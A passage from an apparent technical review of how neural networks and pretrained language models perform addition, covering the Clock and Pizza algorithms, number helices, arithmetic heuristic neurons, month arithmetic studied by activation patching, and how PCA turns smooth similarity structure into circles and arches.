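3. Score every candidate answer c. Its logit is cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer always scores highest, but its lead over its neighbours shrinks as p grows. Networks therefore add up the scores from several circles, because neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another. With p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.99 on the circle with k = 35.

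The second step requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which it can't do just by adding vectors. An attention block can do it because its attention weights depend on the inputs and multiply the contents it moves.

### How Nanda and colleagues found and tested it

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo p = 113, using 30 percent of the possible input pairs. The model first memorised these pairs and began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. A Fourier transform of its embeddings showed six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

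The matrix that converts the activity of the MLP neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity. The Clock algorithm computes these same quantities in its second step.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues split the final logits into waves, deleted some of the frequencies and measured the loss. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, but deleting everything else lowered it by 70 percent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the other waves were only adding noise.

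Another test altered the activity of the MLP neurons, one step earlier. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those ten halved the original loss. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each. Deleting those frequencies from the logits again made the networks worse than chance, and deleting all the others improved them.

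These tests are strong evidence that the answer depends on a few waves in a + b, but weaker evidence for the multiplication, because any method that scores answers with the same waves would also fail without them. Nanda and colleagues found products of the right kind in only two of the attention block's four heads, one for frequency 35 and one for frequency 52. The other two heads mainly amplified the embeddings, so the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 would have to come from the MLP block.

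### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues examined two one-layer models in detail. One was a standard transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that both inputs always counted equally, which prevents the attention block from multiplying. Both models reached perfect accuracy and had circles in their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard model used the Clock and the constant-attention model used a different method, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

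The Pizza algorithm starts from the same embeddings but averages them. The midpoint of the two points on the circle is

(x, y) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

For 7 + 8 on the twelve-mark dial, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), at 225 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, or 90 degrees, the mark for 3. The sum 3 + 0 has the same answer, and its midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), at 45 degrees. This midpoint is in the opposite direction from the centre, but doubling its angle also gives 90 degrees. The midpoints for each answer lie on one line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, which is where the name comes from.

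The network can double the angle without multiplying a by b. It needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. With r = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| for the distance of the midpoint from the centre, this gives

|x| − |y| ≈ r cos(w(a + b)),

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ r sin(w(a + b)).

For 7 + 8 the results are 0 and 0.97, nearly the Clock's point (0, 1). The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. The trained model combined neurons in a more complicated way than these two formulas, but its logits had the same overall form.

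The two algorithms differ in one factor of the logit for a candidate c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

He and colleagues found a closely related mechanism in a two-layer network without attention, with p = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron takes in a multiple of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where the phase φ differs between neurons, and its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase doubles between input and output, just as the angle does in the Pizza algorithm. He and colleagues analyse mathematically the case where the neurons square their input. In that case, if the phases are evenly spread, most of the unwanted terms cancel, leaving a logit proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Pizza logit with its first factor squared.

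### Where one circle fails and several succeed

The extra factor in the Pizza logit is zero when the two inputs lie exactly opposite each other. On the twelve-mark dial, 7 and 1 are opposite, as are 8 and 2. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint can't show which answer is right. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but with p = 59 the factor is only 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite. Small errors elsewhere in the network can then outweigh it.

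The frequency determines which pairs are nearly opposite. The constant-attention model mainly used circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. The table gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| on each circle for three values of a − b.

| Difference between inputs | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Each circle is nearly useless for one of these differences, but another circle then gives a much stronger signal. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the model depends on having several circles by keeping only some principal components of its embeddings. With two components, which form one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the model got every sum wrong at particular differences between the inputs. With six components, it reached 91.4 percent. The standard model reached 100 percent with six, and its accuracy with one circle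 did not depend on the difference.

The constant-attention model also contained three further circles, each with double the frequency of one of the main ones. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. On the twelve-mark dial, 7 and 1 both move to 60 degrees, and the point opposite that is 240 degrees, the mark for their sum, 8. Similarly, 8 and 2 both move to 120 degrees, opposite 300 degrees, the mark for 10. The extra circles therefore work best on opposite points, where the main ones fail. However, they contributed little to the finished model and gave only 16.7 percent accuracy by themselves. Zhong and colleagues suggest that they were more important early in training.

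### Two measures that separate the algorithms

The two models' correct answers and plots of circles looked alike, so Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures that could show which algorithm a model used.

Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. For a logit Q and embeddings E(a) and E(b), it is the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b), averaged over many choices of a, b and c. In the Pizza algorithm, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the gradient symmetry is 1. In an ideal Clock with one circle, the gradients have angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention model scored 0.99. The standard model scored 0.33, well below 1 but above the 0 expected of an ideal Clock.

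The other measure, distance irrelevance, is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among all pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over the differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is close to 0 if the logits depend mostly on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm, and close to 1 if the difference is irrelevant. The constant-attention model scored 0.17 and the standard model 0.85.

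The two measures require different access to the model. Gradient symmetry requires the model's weights, or at least a way to change its embeddings slightly and observe the effect. Distance irrelevance doesn't require the hidden states, but it does require the logit of the right answer for every pair. Someone who sees only a perfectly accurate model's output tokens can't calculate either measure.

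Zhong and colleagues also fitted both logit formulas to the constant-attention model after reducing it to a single circle. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. Without an alternative, 75 percent might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention weights of αM + (1 − α)J, where M is the ordinary attention matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Attention is constant when α is 0 and standard when α is 1. As α increased, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock by both measures, and wider networks switched at higher values of α. Networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

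### One shared plan

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both kinds of network follow one plan, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

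A prime modulus like 59 can't be split into smaller moduli in this way, but a network can still combine rough clues. On a circle of a given frequency, some neurons favour an answer and its neighbours on that circle, a group that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. If the right answer is 10, the circles from the constant-attention model have these groups of five around it:

- k = 17: 55, 3, 10, 17, 24
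- k = 3: 29, 49, 10, 30, 50
- k = 44: 2, 6, 10, 14, 18

Only 10 belongs to all three groups. The network adds graded scores instead of checking membership, but the effect is similar because only the right answer scores highly on every circle.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. For p = 59, their formula gives at least an even chance that four frequencies will put the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For p = 5,900, eight are enough. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and networks without attention. They also found that first-layer neurons in all these networks were close to a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved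 perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

This account is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues if the two describe different levels of the computation. Clock and Pizza describe how a network calculates one circle's contribution to the logits, while the shared plan describes how it gets an answer from several circles, whatever the calculation on each circle. McCracken and colleagues define a model's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, so by their definition there is only one. If the definition includes the operations on each circle, there can still be two algorithms, which differ, for example, in which sums fail when only one circle remains.

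In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) challenges the distinction on the single circle as well. They took a Clock model and a Pizza model published by Zhong and colleagues and ran PCA on the inputs to first-layer MLP neurons that share a frequency. In both models, two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. A pure Clock would have placed all the pairs on a ring, with pairs that have the same sum at the same point. They conclude that the pure Clock does not occur naturally.

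They also trained 703 networks of each type and found that neither of the two measures always separates standard attention from constant attention. But their statistics show that the two types differ substantially in gradient symmetry and less in distance irrelevance. A few first-layer neurons in the standard transformers also contained a wave in a + b, which the Pizza algorithm does not have at that stage. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the group's shorter statement of the argument, describes both types of network as having Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and in the logits.

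The evidence therefore supports a difference of degree better than two sharply separate kinds of network, but it does not show that the two types compute in the same way throughout. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Readout* that models with matching geometry can still use different causal mechanisms. The matching discs describe the input to one set of neurons and do not explain why only the constant-attention model failed at particular differences when Zhong and colleagues reduced each model to one circle.

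## Number circles and helices in pretrained language models

Numbers also lie on circles in the hidden states of general-purpose language models, which are not built around any fixed modulus. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. Each number and answer is a single token. The fine-tuned model got 99.7 percent of new sums right. The researchers converted the output of every attention and MLP block into scores for the possible answers, then used a Fourier transform to split these scores into waves. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

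For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave of period 2 favours all even numbers and a wave of period 10 favours all numbers that end in 8. Much longer waves favour numbers near 108. When Zhou and colleagues filtered long waves out of the MLP blocks, accuracy fell to 36 percent and the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, usually with the right units digit. When they filtered short waves out of the attention blocks, accuracy fell to 78 percent and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing long waves from attention or short waves from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

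The same network reached only 94.4 percent accuracy when trained on addition from random weights, and its scores had no such peaks. It reached perfect accuracy when it started with pretrained number embeddings, which suggests that the periodic features come from pretraining.

### Fitting a helix to the numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their three models, without further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 percent. Most of the detailed work concerns GPT-J, which has the simplest MLP blocks.

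After GPT-J's first layer, a Fourier transform over 360 numbers had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers, probably because a transform of 361 numbers contains no wave with a period of exactly 2. The first principal component increased almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. To capture both the line and the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the hidden state at the token for a number a as

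h(a) = C · B(a),

where B(a) lists nine quantities:

- the number a itself;
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The matrix C gives each of these quantities a direction in the space of hidden states. With a single circle, the points would wind around an axis as the number grows, like a spiral staircase, so the shape is called a helix. With four circles, it is called a "generalised helix". The number 47 lies halfway around the circle of period 2, two fifths of the way around the circle of period 5, seven tenths around that of period 10 and 47 hundredths around that of period 100. The period 100 was chosen partly because people write numbers in base 10. The sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the helix has eight dimensions rather than nine.

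They found C by linear regression, after first reducing the hidden states to 100 principal components. A good fit would show only that the numbers have this shape, so they tested whether the model uses it by patching in the fit itself:

1. Run the model on a sum such as 47 + 25 and fit the hidden state at the token 47.
2. Run the model on a sum with a different first number, such as 12 + 25, and replace the hidden state at the token 12 with the fitted vector for 47.
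3. Measure how much the logit of 72, the answer to the first sum, increases.

The fitted vector keeps only what the helix captures, so if it raises the logit as much as the real hidden state does, the later layers need nothing else from that token. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested a polynomial of degree nine and the first nine principal components of the hidden state. The principal components are a demanding comparison because no other nine directions retain more of the variance. The table shows the increase in the logit for GPT-J, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where each method worked best.

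| Task | Real hidden state | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the real hidden state's effect and the principal components recover 73 percent, so the directions with the most variance are not quite the ones that matter most for adding. The helix also does better than the principal components on subtraction and on odd and even numbers, although all the effects on odd and even numbers are small. It does worse on the other three tasks, and on division it does no better than a polynomial without circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses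 the helix for addition, but that its representation of numbers probably has further structure that other tasks rely on.

Several checks support the result for addition. The helix still beat the principal components when C was fitted on 80 percent of the numbers and tested by patching in the other 20 percent. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to work with any arrangement. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state did about as much damage as removing the whole hidden state.

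A model that represents numbers on a line might also need circles to add them accurately. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, but adding two numbers by their positions on this line and choosing the nearest number gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. Even a very good line is too imprecise to separate 71 from 72, whereas a circle of period 2 places them at opposite points.

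### The Clock with its central step inferred

The answer has to emerge at the last token, the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the hidden state there as a sum of helices for a, b and a + b. At some layers of GPT-J, the helix for a + b alone had more effect than 27 principal components. By patching attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, they arrived at this account of GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0:

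1. The model places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits for the answer.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads were enough to produce 84 percent of the heads' combined effect. Of these, 11 mainly carried the helices for a and b, five carried the helix for a + b, and four were mixed. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to answer 80 percent of the prompts. Waves in a, b and a + b with the same four periods could approximate the input to each of these neurons, and using them in place of the real inputs preserved about 75 percent of the performance. In layers 14 to 18 the neurons' inputs depended mostly on a and b, and from layer 19 they depended mostly on a + b.

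Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, but this depends on how the MLP blocks do the addition in the third step. They suggest that the blocks use the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this calculation. Finding a helix for a + b doesn't show that the models use the Clock, because the Pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, and it does so without multiplying the two inputs.

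There is less evidence for the other two models, where the conclusion rests mainly on the helix for a + b at the last token. This helix had less effect in Llama than in GPT-J and Pythia, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method. One possible reason is that Llama's MLP blocks are gated, so each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from the hidden state.

GPT-J's mistakes give some independent support for the circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were 10 too low and 28 percent were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits summed to more than 10, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. The logits suggest another cause. They usually had a strong wave of period 10, which raises the logits of the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer, and they were generally higher for smaller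 numbers.

### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons rather than the shape of the hidden states. In Llama-3-8B, a probe could reliably extract the answer only at the last token, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. They therefore examined the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, separately for each arithmetic operation.

An automated procedure compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that satisfied a simple rule, and assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap was large enough. The rules included a number range, an even first number, a particular digit pattern and two equal numbers. The procedure matched 91 percent of the neurons to at least one rule. Some neurons responded to both numbers and directly made suitable answers more likely, while others responded to one number and passed information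 on to later layers.

They then tested these labels in two ways. First, they switched off all the neurons for one rule, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent on problems that satisfied the rule, and by less on other problems. Second, they chose which neurons to switch off separately for each problem. Accuracy fell far more when the problem satisfied the neurons' rules than when they switched off the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules the problem satisfied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

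On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues argue that these results make a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely. The results show that the neurons matter and that their labels predict which problems they matter for. But a neuron that helps to set a position on a number circle would also get such a label, and switching it off would also harm performance on the problems that fit the label.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems a model got wrong activated more of the labelled neurons, on average, than the ones it got right. If the model failed because it had too few rules for a problem, the wrong ones should have activated fewer. The difference was that, on the wrong ones, these neurons together boosted the right answer slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people had to define the rules beforehand, and that models with one token per digit might work differently.

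The neurons do not seem to depend on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons that are important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. In Llama-3-8B, however, the shared neurons are in layers where a probe can already decode the answer, so the copied activity may have supplied the finished answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the formats share a route to the output than that they share a method of adding.

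### A group of neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) proposed a more orderly account, in which separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. "Modular" in the title refers to these groups, not to a modulus. Three of the models they studied, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo-2-7B, output a three-digit answer as a single token, so the format doesn't force them to handle the digits separately.

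To find the groups, they used 1,000 additions without carries and looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. For example, a neuron belongs to the units group if it responds similarly to all problems with 7 + 1 in the units column and differently to problems with other units digits. The criterion is broad, and about 60 percent of Llama-3-8B's MLP neurons belonged to one of the groups.

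They tested the groups by swapping them between problems. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. If the units group from the second problem replaces the one in the first, the answer should change to 573. The table shows how often a swap changed the model's answer to the predicted number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
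| OLMo-2-7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

These rates are somewhat favourable because they use the selection threshold that worked best for each group. Still, when a swap moved probability away from the original answer, most of that probability usually went to the predicted number, which had one digit changed and the other two intact.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested whether these groups of neurons in Llama-3-8B pass on carries. They copied the units group's activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 572 if the group contains only the digit, and 582 if it also passes on the carry. Across 200 such pairs, answers without the carry gained much more probability, and the same was true for carries from tens to hundreds. The carry therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the network, though the test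 doesn't locate its source. The groups were selected using problems without carries, so neurons that handle carries had little chance of being included.

The result is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the helix. Moving the ten-mark dial to 2 while the hundred-mark dial stays at 78 would slightly favour 582 over 572, because 82 is closer to 78 than 72 is. In other pairs, the answer that keeps the tens digit would be closer, so over random pairs neither kind of answer should have a clear advantage. The observed preference for keeping the tens digit suggests that Llama-3-8B also represents it as a digit, at least for three-digit sums.

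The results differed for Gemma-2-9B, which writes one digit per token. Just before the first answer digit, it had a large group for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens that mostly faded after a few layers, and none for the units. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens group checks whether there will be a carry, as one-digit lookahead requires.

### Rival accounts or different levels

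The three accounts can describe the same state of a model. For 47 + 25 = 72, for example, the answer on the helix is at mark 0 of the two-mark dial, mark 2 of the five-mark and ten-mark dials, and mark 72 of the hundred-mark dial. At the level of neurons, some respond to even answers, others to answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and others to answers between 60 and 80. At the level of digits, one group favours a 2 in the units column and another favours a 7 in the tens column.

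Baeumel and colleagues found some evidence for this overlap. Among the neurons that distinguished digits best, one in the units group responded to even answers and one in the hundreds group responded to answers from 900 to 999. Both would count as heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' classification. The study was small and relied on inspecting activation patterns, and Baeumel and colleagues call it preliminary.

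These accounts still disagree in some ways. The Clock has to form the sum as a separate quantity, but a loose collection of rules doesn't, since each rule can map the inputs directly to the answers it supports. The Clock also adds 47 and 25 as whole numbers, whereas separate digit groups need a carry from another part of the network.

Ordinary addition is a poor test of whether the model forms the sum, because the sum is also the answer. A hidden state that contains 72 may only reflect that the model is about to output the token 72. A better test would use a task in which the model might compute a sum that it never outputs.

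### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, which appeared in May 2026, provides such a test. Earlier research had found that language models place the months on a circle in calendar order. A model with this circle could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six places around it. It could instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. Both methods give correct answers.

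When asked about intervals of up to 24 months, Llama-3.1-8B got every question right if the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55 percent if the count passed December. Both cases should be equally easy if the model moves around a circle, so the gap is a first hint that it may use another method.

To find out what the model computes, they used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that learns which part of a hidden state to replace. For the starting month, it works as follows:

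1. Take two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October". Swapping only the starting month into the first prompt should change its answer from June to December.
2. Choose k perpendicular directions of length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix R.
3. Replace the first prompt's hidden state h₁ with h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁), where h₂ is the hidden state from the second prompt. This copies the part of h₂ that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged.
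4. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust R until the swaps produce the predicted answers on 3,584 training pairs. Then test it on 512 new pairs.

Unlike PCA, this method chooses directions by their effect on the output. It does not always work. For example, Dalton's learned swaps of carries rarely produced the predicted answer.

The researchers searched for the starting point, the interval and the result separately, and repeated the search for weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary addition. Between 8 and 16 directions were enough for each. The table gives the success rates at the last token, just before and after layer 18's MLP block.

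| Task | Starting point, before MLP | Interval, before MLP | Result, after MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the three calendar and clock tasks, the model still held the two inputs separately before this block. After it, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the result had become possible. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this block. In ordinary addition, the two numbers were harder to separate, but the result became available at the same place.

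The researchers then looked for the circle of months with probes on the first five principal components. They found it throughout the network at the token for the starting month. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the interval, they did not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25. The circle could have been present earlier outside the first five components, as a carry can be, so the failure to find it at layer 18 only suggests that it was absent there.

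### Moving a sum from one task to another

Patching between tasks gave much stronger evidence. When the researchers copied the result of "6 + 8 =" at layer 18 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Patching worked about as often for months as the model answers such questions correctly without it, and at least 40 percent of the time for weekdays and hours.

In the reverse experiment, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to output 14. Across the month questions, it output either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 higher more than 60 percent of the time, and it never output a month. The search had learned its directions within each task, so its training did not ensure that they would work across tasks.

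These swaps also distinguish between the two explanations. On a twelve-month circle, 3 and 15 are the same point because both mean March. But after patching, the model output 3 for questions whose sum was 3 and 15 for questions whose sum was 15, so it had kept the full sum instead of reducing it to a position in the year.

The sum was often correct even when the final answer was wrong. The sum for "twenty months after October" is 30, which the model often failed to convert into June. In 63 percent of the swaps from questions it had answered incorrectly, the addition problem still produced the right sum. Most of these errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts the sum into a month.

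The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, are less well understood. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds place in questions about months because it never needs it there. Dials with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 can't distinguish 14 from 114, because all of these periods divide evenly into 100.

### The neurons behind the sum

The researchers trained probes on ordinary addition to find circles that represent the sum at layer 18. These circles had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the ones with shorter periods also appeared in the other three tasks. None had a period of 12, which the model would have needed to count months by moving around a calendar circle.

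They then used these dials to steer the model. In "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so setting the dials to 6 should change the answer to June. Averaged over all the prompts, steering worked for all the tasks, but only when they placed the points at ten times the normal distance from the centre of each circle. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failing on "three months after January".

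Steering required a tenfold increase, which suggests that later layers also use information about the sum that these directions do not contain. Values that large may never occur when the model runs normally. Steering is therefore weaker evidence than the swaps, which used values from real runs at their original size.

To find the neurons that set the dials, the researchers compared each neuron's output direction in layer 18 with the directions learned for the result of an addition. They chose a cut-off by eye and kept the 28 neurons that matched most closely, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the MLP block. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for intervals of no more than one full cycle.

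| Task | Normal | 28 neurons switched off | Only these 28 active in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |

In this layer at least, many of these neurons look like heuristics individually but are parts of an organised calculation. One responds when an odd number and an even number are added, and another when both are even. The neurons form groups by period, and each group acts on the dial with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each add up to an arrow that points approximately to the position of 22 on their dial. Switching off only the two neurons for odd and even sums moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

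The neurons may also perform the missing step of the Clock. Llama's MLP blocks are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the hidden state. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depended mainly on the starting point and the other on the interval, which gives the kind of product the Clock needs. The researchers propose this only as a hypothesis. In ordinary addition, however, both readings depended on both numbers.

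The researchers did not study how the model converts 14 into February. They also have no good explanation for two weekday results. The sums for weekday questions were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1, while steering worked best with Saturday as day 0.

Fourier features also seem to matter less in some newer models. Juan and colleagues applied the same kind of learned swap to Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts both text and images. Swapping along 22 learned directions changed the whole answer as predicted in 69 to 86 percent of cases. The 11 directions that best matched Fourier features accounted for only 23 percent of this effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

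Gemma4-12B-it writes one digit per token, so Juan and colleagues could also test whether it represents more of the answer than the digit it is about to write. They separated the learned directions into 9 that the output layer uses to choose between digits and 13 that have no direct effect on that choice. They then swapped one number for another along those 13 directions, using pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6 percent of cases the second digit changed to that of the other number. The model had therefore usually computed information about the second digit before it wrote the first.

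## Patterns produced by the data or by the projection

Circles in a network's hidden states don't show that it adds by angles, even though a network that adds this way needs them. PCA turns many kinds of smooth data into waves, whatever process produced the data. Language models' training text also already contains number patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

### How PCA makes waves

The coordinates in a PCA plot depend only on how similar the items are to one another. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the centred vectors of n items, such as the twelve months, and let Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ be the similarity of items i and j. If v is a principal component with variance λ, item i has the coordinate zᵢ = xᵢ · v, and

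Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ zⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ xⱼ(xⱼ · v) = xᵢ · nCv = nλ zᵢ.

The list of coordinates is therefore an eigenvector of the similarity matrix G.

Now suppose that the items lie on a ring and that the similarity of two items depends only on the number of steps s between them, so that Gᵢⱼ = g(s) and g(s) = g(−s). Try the wave zⱼ = cos(wj), where w = 2πk/n and k is a whole number. With j = i + s,

Σₛ g(s) cos(w(i + s)) = cos(wi) Σₛ g(s) cos(ws) − sin(wi) Σₛ g(s) sin(ws).

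The last sum is zero because each step in one direction cancels the same step in the other. This leaves the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same constant and therefore the same variance. Plotting the two waves against each other puts the items on an exact circle.

For example, take twelve items arranged in a circle, whose similarity falls in equal steps from 3, for an item with itself, to −3, for the item opposite. The first two principal components are the cosine and sine of a single turn around the circle, and they account for 83 percent of the variance. The plot looks like a clock face, although no addition has been performed. Physicists know the same effect from regular grids, where *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the principal components to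 Fourier waves.

A line has ends, so the waves no longer fit exactly. The simplest case is a random walk, in which each item's vector is the previous one plus independent noise. In a space with many dimensions, the squared distance between two items is then nearly proportional to the number of steps between them, and the coordinates along component k are close to

zᵢ ∝ cos(πk(i − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

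The variance of the kth component falls as 1/k². The first component is half a wave, which runs steadily from one end of the line to the other and accounts for about 61 percent of the variance. The second is a full wave, which returns to where it started and accounts for about 15 percent. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting the second against the first gives an arch.

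If similarity instead falls off exponentially with distance, the first component also turns back near the ends. The arch then becomes a horseshoe, whose ends bend towards each other without meeting. Ecologists have long known this shape, and *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes how a simple gradient between ecological communities appears as a curve in such plots.

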